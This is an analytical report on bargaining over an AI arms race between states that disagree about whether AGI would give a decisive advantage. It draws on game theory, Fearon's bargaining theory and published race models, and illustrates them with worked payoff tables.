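# Bargaining over an arms race when the parties disagree about whether a technology is decisive

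## The bargaining problem and the ideas it uses

Rivals developing the same powerful technology may each rush because they fear the other, and they may then try to negotiate a limit that would leave both safer. The negotiation takes an unusual form when they disagree about what the technology will bring. One party may regard it as decisive, meaning that the first to possess it gains an advantage that rivals can neither match nor counter afterwards. That party expects a *threshold payoff*, which goes almost wholly to whoever first reaches a given capability. Its rival may expect a *diffuse payoff*, which grows with each improvement and reaches followers as well as the leader. In what follows, a *believer* is a party that treats the threshold as decisive and a *sceptic* is one that does not, and neither term implies that the party is right.

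In 2024 a large American delegation went to Geneva to discuss the dangers of artificial intelligence with Chinese officials. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), which draws on four people who attended, reports that the Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. Beijing regards these American limits on sales of advanced technology as an attempt to hold China back. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, later said that the Chinese naturally see a trap in any American proposal to limit a capability.

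The Americans were just as puzzled. Many of them think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI able to do any intellectual task that a human can, will transform the world. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment, told the newspaper that people with this view cannot believe China isn't focused on AGI too, and wonder whether its talk of practical applications hides a secret programme. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, also doubts China's claim that it isn't interested in AGI, and thinks it has fallen behind unintentionally.

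The delegates in Geneva discussed risks, not a cap on development, and the two governments have not agreed on a cap since. After a summit in September 2026, they agreed on a dialogue and a channel for reporting dangerous incidents, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. In November their presidents agreed, though not in any written statement, that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, VOA reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Their public positions remain far apart. President Trump says that the nation that leads in AI "wins", while China pursues wide adoption of its cheaper, open models, the Associated Press reported in *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

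If one party believes the technology is decisive and the other doubts it, a negotiation over a cap raises three questions. The first is whether each party would race without an agreement. The second is whether there is any agreement that both would sign, each judging by its own beliefs. The third is whether they would keep to it afterwards.

### Two games

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Much writing on technology races starts from two of game theory's simplest models.

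The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) opens with two bank robbers in separate cells, who can each confess or stay silent. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on firearms charges. Each robber does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but if both confess they end up worse off than if both had stayed silent. In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher at the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play a game with this structure a hundred times in a row.

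In an arms race, *restraint* (developing at the ordinary, safer pace) corresponds to silence and *acceleration* (hurrying) to confession. The numbers below are illustrative. Higher numbers are better, and the first number in each cell belongs to the party choosing the row.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival restrains | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **Accelerate** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

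Accelerating brings a party 5 instead of 4 if its rival restrains, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival accelerates. So both accelerate and get 1 each, when they could have had 4 each by restraining. Mutual acceleration is the table's only *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of choices from which no party can do better by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the argument for accelerating requires each party to know only its own payoffs. This matters when beliefs differ, because a party that believes these are its payoffs will accelerate whatever it thinks its rival wants or believes.

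Now change one number. Let accelerating alone bring 2 instead of 5, because a lead is worth less or because hurrying is more dangerous.

| Coordination game | Rival restrains | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 4, 4 | 0, 2 |
| **Accelerate** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Mutual restraint is now an equilibrium, because a party that abandons it drops from 4 to 2. Mutual acceleration is still an equilibrium too, because a party that restrains alone gets 0 instead of 1. This is a *coordination game*, with the same payoffs that a LessWrong post on the stag hunt gives for two hunters. The hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone, but one who waits for the stag while the other chases hares gets nothing. Skyrms writes in *The Stag Hunt* that the game involves a tension between risk and mutual benefit, and a question of trust.

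Let *p* be the chance that the rival restrains. In the coordination game's table, restraint is worth 4*p* on average and acceleration is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, so a party should restrain whenever it puts *p* above one third. In the prisoner's dilemma table, acceleration is worth 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 4*p* + 1, which exceeds the 4*p* from restraint by 1 whatever the value of *p*. Reassurance can therefore lead parties to restrain in the coordination game, but in the prisoner's dilemma the payoffs themselves have to change, for example through a penalty for cheating.

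The two tables differ only in the value of being alone in front, which is what a believer and a sceptic disagree about. So the believer may see a prisoner's dilemma where the sceptic sees a coordination game, even when both face the same rival and the same technology.

### What an agreement has to beat

A party judges a proposed agreement against its *fallback*, which is what it expects to happen if the parties don't reach an agreement. If it expects a race, its fallback is worth 1 in either table. The *contract zone* is the set of agreements that each party, by its own beliefs, prefers to its fallback. If the contract zone is empty, even skilful negotiators can't find an agreement that every party prefers to its fallback.

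The political scientist James Fearon applied this idea to states on the brink of war. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) argued that because fighting is costly and risky, under very broad conditions some settlement exists that both states would prefer to war. He then asked why rational leaders ever fight, and found essentially two answers. Either states have private information about their strength and resolve and a motive to misrepresent it, or they cannot credibly promise to uphold a bargain that both prefer.

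Fearon also notes a close parallel with lawsuits, where the effect of beliefs on the contract zone is easy to calculate. Suppose a plaintiff claims 100 and a trial would cost each side 10. If both put the plaintiff's chance of winning at 50 per cent, the plaintiff expects to net 40 from a trial and the defendant expects to lose 60, so the contract zone runs from 40 to 60. If the plaintiff instead puts that chance at 80 per cent and the defendant puts it at 20, the plaintiff will accept nothing below 70 and the defendant will pay nothing above 30. There is no longer a contract zone, even though only the parties' beliefs have changed. With this claim and these legal costs, a zone exists only if the plaintiff's estimate exceeds the defendant's by less than 20 percentage points, because settling saves the two sides a combined 20.

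Sometimes an agreement would benefit one party greatly and hurt the other slightly. A *side payment* is something of value that one party gives the other, outside the main subject of the agreement, to make signing worthwhile. If a limit would leave one rival 5 units better off than its fallback and the other 2 units worse off, the second will refuse. A transfer that both value at between 2 and 5 units would give each a reason to sign. A side payment could be something other than money, such as looser export controls, a subject the Chinese delegates kept raising in Geneva.

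The existence of a contract zone does not guarantee that an agreement would last. In the prisoner's dilemma, both parties prefer mutual restraint, worth 4, to a fallback of 1, so both would sign a deal. But each would gain by breaking it, because cheating brings 5. In the coordination game, the same deal needs no enforcement as long as each party expects the other to keep it.

### Disagreement about facts and conflict of interest

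People can agree on every relevant fact and still have a conflict of interest, because they want different things. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes two friends who have different favourite coffee shops, but who would both rather be together in the less-liked shop than alone in the favourite. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium. The friends don't dispute any facts about the coffee, but each would like the other to give way.

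Two climbers who both want to reach the summit and come home alive may still quarrel if only one of them expects a storm. Rival states can be in a similar position. Each may want to lead, dread subordination and fear an accident to the same degree, and they may differ only in what they think winning would bring. If one thinks a six-month lead will last for good and the other thinks it will disappear within a couple of years, they will value winning very differently.

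Real arguments for racing tend to mix factual and moral premises. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), separate the premises behind the view that the United States should race. Some are factual: that AGI is feasible soon, that it would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, and that China is also rushing to build it. They point out that losing the race would be much less bad if AI gives no decisive advantage. The moral case for racing also needs the premise that the world would be much better off if America won. A Chinese negotiator could accept all the factual premises and still reject that one.

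The distinction matters in a negotiation because evidence may narrow a disagreement about facts but will not settle a conflict of interest, for which a side payment may work better. A party can also profess a belief because it is useful. A sceptic may call the threshold a fantasy in the hope that the rival will slow down, and a believer may warn of catastrophe in order to preserve a lead. Both suspicions were present around the Geneva talks. Sullivan thought that the Chinese saw a trap, and some Americans suspected a hidden programme. The Los Angeles Times describes a familiar pattern in which Beijing wins concessions by claiming to be behind.

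Theorists who think that two sincere parties would agree if they pooled everything they knew usually assume a *common prior*. A prior is the belief that someone holds before seeing a given body of evidence, and parties with a common prior would hold the same beliefs if they had the same information. Any difference between their beliefs must therefore come from one having seen something that the other has not. On that assumption, the plaintiff and the defendant above disagree because one of them knows something about the case that the other does not. Without it, they could read the same file and still reach estimates of 80 and 20 per cent. Whether the assumption is reasonable has long been disputed.

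### A gap in the race models

Most formal models of technology races leave out disagreement about the prize. In Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), AI companies compete for a single commercial prize that they all value equally. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) uses the same profit formula for both firms, in which profit rises with a firm's own progress and falls with its rival's. Roussel and colleagues assume that two states would gain the same advantage from winning and suffer the same harm from losing control of an AI, and leave differing beliefs about that harm to future work.

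One partial exception is *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), in which each player thinks its own AI is more likely to be safe than its rival's. This raises the reward for going first by the damage from a catastrophe multiplied by the difference between the two estimated chances of safety. The players disagree about safety, but not about how much there is to win.

The omission is clearest in work for RAND. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) assume that both countries have the same information and therefore the same view of benefits and risks. The extensions they list but do not make include countries that gain or lose different amounts, countries that hold private information and, as a separate item, countries with "differing perceptions" of the same information. They say that this last extension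 would change the expected payoffs and the strategies, but they do not work out how. It is the case of the believer and the sceptic, which a common prior rules out.

Fearon and the writers on lawsuits studied parties with different expectations about who would win a war or a trial. Studying parties who disagree about the prize in a technology race requires combining the race models with bargaining theory. Several results in later sections come from this combination, and the report marks a result as a derivation if no named author has published it.

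## What it means for a technology to be decisive

The believer and the sceptic disagree about how the prize depends on the two parties' capabilities. To express the difference exactly in simple formulas, let *x* be a party's own capability and *y* its rival's, measured on the same scale.

With a threshold payoff, the first party to reach a capability level *T* gets all of a prize *V*. The other party gets nothing, however close it was to reaching *T* first and however capable it later becomes.

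In another kind of contest, the parties split the prize in proportion to capability. If the prize is worth *V*, a party with capability *x* whose rival has capability *y* gets *V* × *x* / (*x* + *y*). One party's gain is still the other's loss, but the party that is behind keeps a share, and a small lead brings only a slightly larger share.

A diffuse payoff is profit that continues year after year. It rises with a party's own capability *x* and falls with its rival's capability *y*, as in *ax* − *by*. If *a* is larger than *b*, both parties gain when both improve by the same amount. Fudenberg and Koh's profit formula for competing firms is of this general kind.

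The table below uses illustrative values of 100 for the prize, 12 for the threshold and 6*x* − *y* for the yearly profit. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

| Capability of leader, follower | Threshold (paid once) | Proportional split (paid once) | Flow (every year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11, 10 | 0, 0 | 52, 48 | 56, 49 |
| 12, 11 | 100, 0 | 52, 48 | 61, 54 |
| 16, 15 | 100, 0 | 52, 48 | 81, 74 |
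| 20, 10 | 100, 0 | 67, 33 | 110, 40 |

When the leader has just reached 12 and the follower is at 11, being ahead is worth 100 under the threshold payoff, about 4 under the proportional split and 7 a year under the flow. By the time they reach 16 and 15, the follower is well past the threshold but still gets nothing under the threshold payoff, because it arrived second. Its yearly profit under the flow has risen from 54 to 74.

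A flow of gains can still produce a large gap. A difference of 7 a year adds up to 140 over twenty years, which is more than the threshold prize. So a sceptic who expects diffuse gains also has to believe that followers can catch up.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* takes a pure form of the threshold view, in which the first state to achieve AGI would end the other's sovereignty. In an ordinary patent race, by contrast, the first mover gains some market share. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that a race needs a finish line, which is why people don't describe competition over GDP as a race.

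### Decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the strongest version of the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014), defining a *decisive strategic advantage* as a level of technological and other advantages great enough to allow "complete world domination". A technology can be decisive between two rivals without meeting that standard, and later writers have adapted the term. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) refers to a decisive military advantage over states that lack superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental tasks. The economist Tobias Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a self-reinforcing lead that grows until the follower has no feasible way to restore the balance in time to matter.

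Under all these definitions, whether a technology is decisive depends on the rival. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that dominating the world may require much more than being able to threaten destruction. A state with a large nuclear arsenal can destroy its rival's cities without being able to rule them.

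People often confuse decisiveness with other properties, such as first-mover advantage. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) uses "first-mover advantage" to mean only a temporary lead. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) describes a race driven by the expectation of a first-mover advantage that is "overwhelming and enduring", and those two qualities make such an advantage decisive.

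A technology can also be dangerous without being decisive. Fearon expects AGI to help terrorists make biological weapons but doubts that it would let one great power dominate another. Conversely, someone could expect AGI to be decisive and perfectly controllable. People can also think a technology is feasible without thinking it would be decisive. In a letter quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, is sceptical of the decisive strategic advantage but not of AI itself. A decisive technology need not be imminent either. Someone who believes AGI will be decisive may expect it to reach that threshold in fifty years, while a sceptic may expect AGI next year and think that its benefits will spread.

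### The argument in four premises

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call the believer's view of AI the "dominance doctrine". The reasoning has four premises:

1. AI capability will make a sudden jump.
2. Whoever makes the jump first will keep the lead.
3. The leader will be able to convert the lead into military or economic power.
4. The rival will have no effective counter.

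A party can doubt the conclusion without rejecting any premise outright. For example, someone who gives each of the four premises an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all four together a chance of about 41 per cent. Someone who gives each premise 50 per cent should give all four together about 6 per cent. Two parties can therefore differ moderately on every premise and still end up far apart on the conclusion.

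### A jump in capability

Believers expect the jump to come from AI that does AI research. The supply of human experts now limits the pace of that research. Amadori and colleagues explain that once AI systems do most of the work, the pace will depend on how good the best systems are at research, and each improved system will speed up work on the next. AI may also ease shortages of computing power if it designs faster and more efficient chips. Writers call this process an *intelligence explosion*. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, say that its early stages are arguably already visible, given how much AI engineering now relies on coding agents.

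Katzke and Futerman argue that the suddenness matters because a gradual rise would let other states start their own projects and stay roughly level, and would give them time to see what was coming and interfere. In the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post on Bostrom's chapter, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano similarly accepted that a very fast change could be decisive, especially if it surprised most of the world, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

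Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether any single advance in AI would be decisive. Suppose that AI passes through numbered levels of capability. Advocates of racing seem to imagine that whoever reaches some level *N* can dominate everyone below, including a rival at level *N* − 1. Dominance may instead require a very wide gap, such as level 30 against level 15. In that case reaching a particular level would not settle the race, and the leader would have to keep widening its lead.

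An intelligence explosion could give one state a decisive lead over its rivals. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that the faster AI improves, the more likely its developers are to lose control of it, in which case no state holds the advantage. If they are right, the winner of the race is less likely to gain a decisive advantage, though an intelligence explosion is no less likely to happen.

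### A lead that lasts

If better AI speeds up AI research, a small lead at the start of an intelligence explosion should grow. This is the believer's best reason for thinking the leader will stay ahead. Sytsma examines a broader version of this argument in a model for RAND, in which a leading bloc and a following bloc differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and their hardware.

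In many versions of the model, each gap would fade if nothing sustained it, because followers imitate. But using AI produces experience that improves it, and better AI encourages wider use. As long as hardware does not limit use, the leader pulls away if the product of these two feedback strengths exceeds the product of the two rates of fading. In one of Sytsma's illustrative cases, both gaps fade at a rate of 0.25 a year and the feedback strengths are 0.05 and 0.1. The follower catches up because the product of the feedbacks, 0.005, is well below the product of the fading rates, 0.0625. In another case, both fading rates are 0.2 and both feedback strengths are 0.9. The products are then 0.04 for fading and 0.81 for feedback, so the leader pulls away without any intelligence explosion.

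Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with widely varying assumptions and initial leads of between three months and two years. The follower caught up in about a fifth of the runs. In about half, the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within twenty years. These figures are shares of the assumptions Sytsma tried, not probabilities, and in every run AGI can replace human labour completely and stays under control. Of the hundredfold gaps, 96 per cent arose in runs where AI progress fed directly on itself. Ordinary economic feedback alone could produce lasting dominance, but rarely on that scale.

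Sceptics answer that followers have an advantage of their own, since copying is easier than discovering. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) makes the case that one country could become economically dominant, and calls this the most convincing objection. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for parts of the twentieth century by adopting technologies that already existed. In AI, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 built on American training techniques. Even OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, which included a graph of how performance rose with computing power, made similar systems easier to build. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

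Rivals can also steal the technology. *Against racing to AGI* puts AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, on which only level 5 would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. A thief would still need the skill to run and improve a stolen model, but theft could suddenly shrink a large lead. Wang likewise thinks Chinese companies would probably follow closely if American ones achieved superintelligence.

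In a comment on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a reader argues that secrets will be easier to keep once AI systems do the research. No human will need to know the important ones, so foreign services will have nobody to recruit, and it should be easier to stop AI systems from leaking than a whole industry of people. The commenter thinks a head start of years would be enough, and that months might be. This is plausible for the late stages of an intelligence explosion, but a leader would have little such protection earlier, while people still do much of the work and a thief can still catch up.

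### Conversion into power

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of the 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, that billions of automated scientists and engineers could make decades of military progress in a short time. He illustrates the military advantage this would give with the 1991 Gulf War, in which Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army but lost heavily to a coalition whose technology was twenty or thirty years ahead.

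The coalition, however, had spent those decades building the weapons and training people to use them. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon doubts that AI could remove this delay. Even if AGI produced a brilliant idea for a drone swarm, someone would still have to set up factories and production processes, and an army would have to reorganise itself around the drones. Each stage involves thousands of decisions by people with different goals and knowledge. Fearon suspects that the greatest military gains will go to whichever country can reform its defence industry, and that such reform depends more on government and society than on AI.

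Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies how technologies spread, reaches a similar conclusion from history. *Engines of Power*, his 2023 article with Allan Dafoe, compares AI with electricity as a *general-purpose technology*, one with uses throughout an economy. According to *Against racing to AGI*, the record of such technologies leads Ding and Dafoe to think it rather unlikely that a state could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. Katzke and Futerman cite the same article when they say that other states could keep up militarily if AI spread gradually, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did. In that case, a country might gain more from using AI across its economy than from inventing it first.

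Believers can object that history is a poor guide because no earlier technology could help with its own adoption. AGI could design the factories and train the staff, which would shorten some of the delays that Fearon and Ding describe, but it would not settle arguments between ministries or produce steel.

A further problem with converting a lead into economic dominance is that using the lead tends to spread it. Forethought expects an American lead in AGI to provide abundant mental labour, which is worth most when combined with workers, factories and raw materials. Most of those are outside the United States. American AI might therefore teach German workers to build advanced robots in German factories, and the next generation of robots would start out in Germany too. A government could forbid selling AI labour abroad, but it would give up much of the income that was supposed to make the country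 dominant.

### No effective counter

The last premise is the hardest to establish against a nuclear-armed rival. Its defenders imagine AI that could find every submarine and mobile missile launcher, disable the rival's command system, or build a shield no missile could get through. With any of these, the leader could attack or make threats without fear of retaliation.

Fearon replies that to escape nuclear deterrence, the leader would need either a first strike that disarmed its rival completely or a nearly perfect defence. A disarming strike involves thousands of uncertain steps that all have to work the first time, and nobody can test it under real conditions. The rival can add decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. If missile defences became excellent, the rival could smuggle bombs into the leader's cities or deliver them by sea. Fearon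 uses North Korea to show that even a small country can deter an attack. Its population is 2 per cent of China's, but its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade.

The argument covers many cases, but not all. Fearon admits he has no answer if AI could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders. He also concedes that AI could help a state seize marginal territory, where the defender might not risk nuclear war. And states with neither nuclear weapons nor allies to protect them have no comparable defence.

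Rendall and colleagues object to relying on present-day imagination, because a threat that is hard to conceive of need not be improbable. They compare people who speculate about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. Their argument is a fair warning against certainty, but it gives no reason to assume that the leader would succeed. A state that attacked would be risking its cities on an untried capability.

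The rival may also act before the leader reaches the threshold. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention sabotage and missile strikes on data centres, either of which could halt a project almost at once. They add that AI might also improve defences against such attacks, and that nobody knows what a state would be willing to do to stop a rival.

If a country's lead were purely economic and it produced almost all the world's output, it would not have to disarm anyone, and its rival could do little to restore the balance. Yet Fearon argues that economic size no longer gives a state the power to conquer a nuclear-armed opponent. AGI could thus be decisive in Sytsma's sense but fall well short of Bostrom's.

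Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not call any of their doubts conclusive, but they do change the payoffs in their model of the race. Mutual restraint is worth 3 to each party, and they lower the value of racing against a rival that holds back from 4 to 3. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, the one that is best whatever the rival does. Under the new payoffs, however, racing is still never worse than restraint. If the rival races, a party gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, and if the rival holds back, it gets 3 either way. It follows, though they do not say so, that a party would have a positive reason to answer restraint with restraint only if racing alone were worth less than 3.

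### Three hard cases

Electricity transformed economies and armies, but it was not decisive, because no level of generating capacity gave the first state to reach it command over the others. Public power stations opened in the 1880s, and factories then took decades to rearrange their machinery around electric motors, so the gains came gradually.

HMS *Dreadnought*, which Britain put into service in 1906, was faster than earlier battleships and had far more heavy guns, which made the older ships obsolete. Britain had more of those older ships than anyone else, so the new design wiped out much of its lead. Germany had its own dreadnoughts in service by 1909. Naval strength then depended heavily on how many dreadnoughts each side built, which resembles a proportional split much more than a threshold.

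The American nuclear monopoly comes closest to a case of decisive technology. It lasted from 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949, and the United States had already used the weapon. Sam Roggeveen of the Lowy Institute is confident that the Second World War would have taken another course if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the bomb first, but he is less sure that coming second mattered as much in the Cold War. Both judgements can be right, since an advantage may be decisive against one opponent and not another.

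Two commenters on KatjaGrace's post disagreed about whether the bomb could have been decisive in a hypothetical war between the United States and the Soviet Union. One thought the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities and quickly building more bombs. The other replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, had good air defences, and would probably have overrun the rest of Europe. The reply is strongest for the first year, when the United States had only a few bombs.

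American leaders did not attempt such an attack, and the monopoly did not win them an agreement on controlling the bomb. The Soviet Union had its own bomb within four years, so a rival could match the advantage. Someone who believes the bomb was decisive can still argue that four years would have been long enough for a state willing to use its monopoly, and that Bostrom's definition concerns what an advantage makes possible, whether or not its owner acts on it.

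## Race models in which both sides see the same prize

The parties in the models below agree about the prize, so these models provide a baseline for seeing what changes when a believer races a sceptic. The size of the winner's advantage differs between models and often within one, so the same model can describe a race between two believers or between two sceptics.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman started this line of work with *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The winner's choice determines the chance of a disaster. Teams take more risks if they strongly dislike a rival winning, much as they would for a larger prize. They also take more risks, on average, when they know more about each other's capabilities.

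Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager qualified that last result in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024). Learning that a race is close makes it more dangerous, but learning that one side is far ahead can make it safer, because haste is then unlikely to change who wins. They also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly raises the chance of winning. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, adds market structure to a model of the same type, in which developers decide once how much safety to sacrifice.

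### A single choice

Abraham and colleagues model the race as one simultaneous choice between restraint and acceleration. One of two countries will develop AGI first and receive *A*, and the other will receive *B*. The *prize gap*, *G*, is *A* − *B*. If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance of coming first falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, the *shared danger*, whoever wins.

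The table gives a country's expected payoffs, with an example in which *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3.

| Own choice, rival's choice | Expected payoff | If *c* is 10 | If *c* is 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrain, restrain | (*A* + *B*)/2 | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerate, restrain | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | 66 | 51 |
| Restrain, accelerate | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* | 34 | 19 |
| Accelerate, accelerate | (*A* + *B*)/2 − *c* | 50 | 35 |

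If the rival shows restraint, a country that accelerates raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. This increase is worth (0.5 − *x*)*G*, or 16 in the example. But accelerating also creates the shared danger, so the country gains only if (0.5 − *x*)*G* is greater than *c*.

Now suppose the rival accelerates. The danger already exists, and a country that accelerates in reply does not add to it. Accelerating raises the country's chance of coming first from *x* to 0.5, and this increase is again worth 16. Accelerating is therefore the best reply to acceleration, however large the danger.

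The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − *x*)*G* is greater than *c*, as when *c* is 10, and a coordination game when it is less than *c*, as when *c* is 25.

The same table can be used to calculate how likely the rival must be to restrain before a country should do the same, although Abraham and colleagues do not calculate this. Accelerating always brings the gain from speed, (0.5 − *x*)*G*, but it adds to the danger only if the rival restrains. If *p* is again the chance that the rival restrains, a country should restrain when *p* × *c* is greater than (0.5 − *x*)*G*. In the example, it should restrain if *p* is above 64 per cent when *c* is 25, and above 16 per cent when *c* is 100.

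These results depend on the assumption that two hurried projects are no more dangerous than one. Abraham and colleagues list this among the assumptions that future work could change. If a second hurried project added more danger than the gain from speed was worth, restraint would be the best choice even against a rival that accelerated.

### When danger fails to deter

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* takes the cancelling of the danger much further. It models a country's decision about whether to deploy an AGI that may be unsafe. Suppose the AGI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and costs 10 to deploy, and each country would lose 100 in a catastrophe. If the AGI is safe, the first country to deploy it receives its whole value, *V*, and the other gets nothing.

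The leader can then expect 0.8*V* − 20 − 10, where the 20 is the expected cost of catastrophe. The follower can expect −20, because the catastrophe would strike it too. The expected cost of catastrophe is the same for both, so it cancels out, and leading is better than following whenever *V* is above 12.5. Yet deployment has a positive expected payoff only if *V* is above 37.5. The paper calls the range between these values the "suicide region", where each country deploys at an expected loss because it expects to lose even more by coming second.

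A worse catastrophe makes the region larger. If the damage to each country is 500, leading is still better than following once *V* passes 12.5, but deployment isn't worthwhile until *V* reaches 137.5. The paper contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that holds back avoids the war. Expected damage there counts only against attacking, so greater damage does deter attack.

Sharing the prize can eliminate the region. In the first example, if the follower received 40 per cent of the value of a safe AGI, leading would be better than following only when *V* was above 62.5, the same threshold above which deployment would become worthwhile. The required share approaches one half as the damage grows.

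The conclusion that danger does not deter depends on the model's assumption that if one country waits, the other will deploy an equally unsafe system. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* notes that Abraham and colleagues study the choice before a race begins, whereas its own model treats the rival's acceleration as the default. The two models agree once the rival has accelerated, because the shared danger then no longer affects the choice in Abraham and colleagues' RAND game either. The danger can still deter a country that thinks its own restraint would lead the rival to wait.

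In Roussel and colleagues' model, the danger depends on who wins. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers, while a state that pauses and wins has no such risk. Because a state that pauses can still win, their "pause" is closer to slow, careful development than to a halt. Pausing also reduces the chance of catastrophe even if the rival races, because the careful state might win.

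A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. When *W* is 1, the loser gets nothing, and when *W* is 0, it does as well as the winner. The model has three other variables: the cost of losing control, the gap in capability between the two states, and the uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build the technology. Together they produce four regimes:

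- In *Preemption*, the only stable outcome is that both states race.
- In *Trust*, either both race or both pause, as in a coordination game.
- In *Safe Harmony*, each state pauses whatever the other does.
- In *Subversion*, the leading state pauses while the laggard races.

The next table applies the paper's formulas for the boundaries to two equally capable states, at the lower of the two uncertainty levels in the paper's charts. It expresses the harm from losing control relative to the value of a safe victory.

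| Winner's advantage *W* | Preemption | Trust | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cost below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| 0.7 | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | Above 5.9 |
| 0.3 | Never | Below 2.0 | Above 2.0 |

When *W* is 0.3, mutual restraint is stable even if losing control does no harm beyond forfeiting the prize, because coming first is not worth enough to justify the 15 per cent chance that a state that races will lose its victory. When *W* is 1, restraint is stable only if losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good.

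Subversion requires a gap in capability. Suppose *W* is 1 and the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both states behaved alike. By the same formulas, Subversion then occurs when the harm from losing control is between about 1.4 and 3.6. The leader can pause and still have a 62 per cent chance of winning, so it prefers safety. The laggard races even though the leader pauses, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12 per cent to 38 per cent.

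Roussel and colleagues also found that greater uncertainty about the technology makes a pause easier to sustain. Speeding up adds less to a side's chance of winning when neither side knows how much development remains. With *W* at 1 and equal capability, doubling their uncertainty variable lowers the cost at which mutual restraint becomes stable from 1.6 to about 0.8.

### Gains before the finish

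So far the parties have gained something only when the race ends. But AI already earns money and has military uses, so a country may also care about what it gains in the meantime. Abraham and colleagues extend their game to include these gains. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability *q*, in which case the countries receive an interim return. On average, *N* = *q*/(1 − *q*) such rounds pass before AGI arrives.

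Let *m* be a country's return in a round of mutual restraint and *f* its return from accelerating alone. If both countries stick to restraint, each can expect (*A* + *B*)/2 + *Nm*. If one accelerates throughout while its rival restrains, it can expect (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* + *Nf*. Comparing the two shows that mutual restraint is an equilibrium when

(0.5 − *x*)*G* − *c* < *N*(*m* − *f*).

The left side is the net temptation from the final prize, as in the one-shot game. The right side is the payoff from restraint along the way, relative to that from acceleration.

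This second term can make restraint stable. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, the gain from speed is 16 and the shared danger is 10, so the net temptation to accelerate is 6. If three rounds pass on average before AGI arrives, restraint becomes stable once it earns over 2 more per round than acceleration. That might happen if rushed products fail or put customers off.

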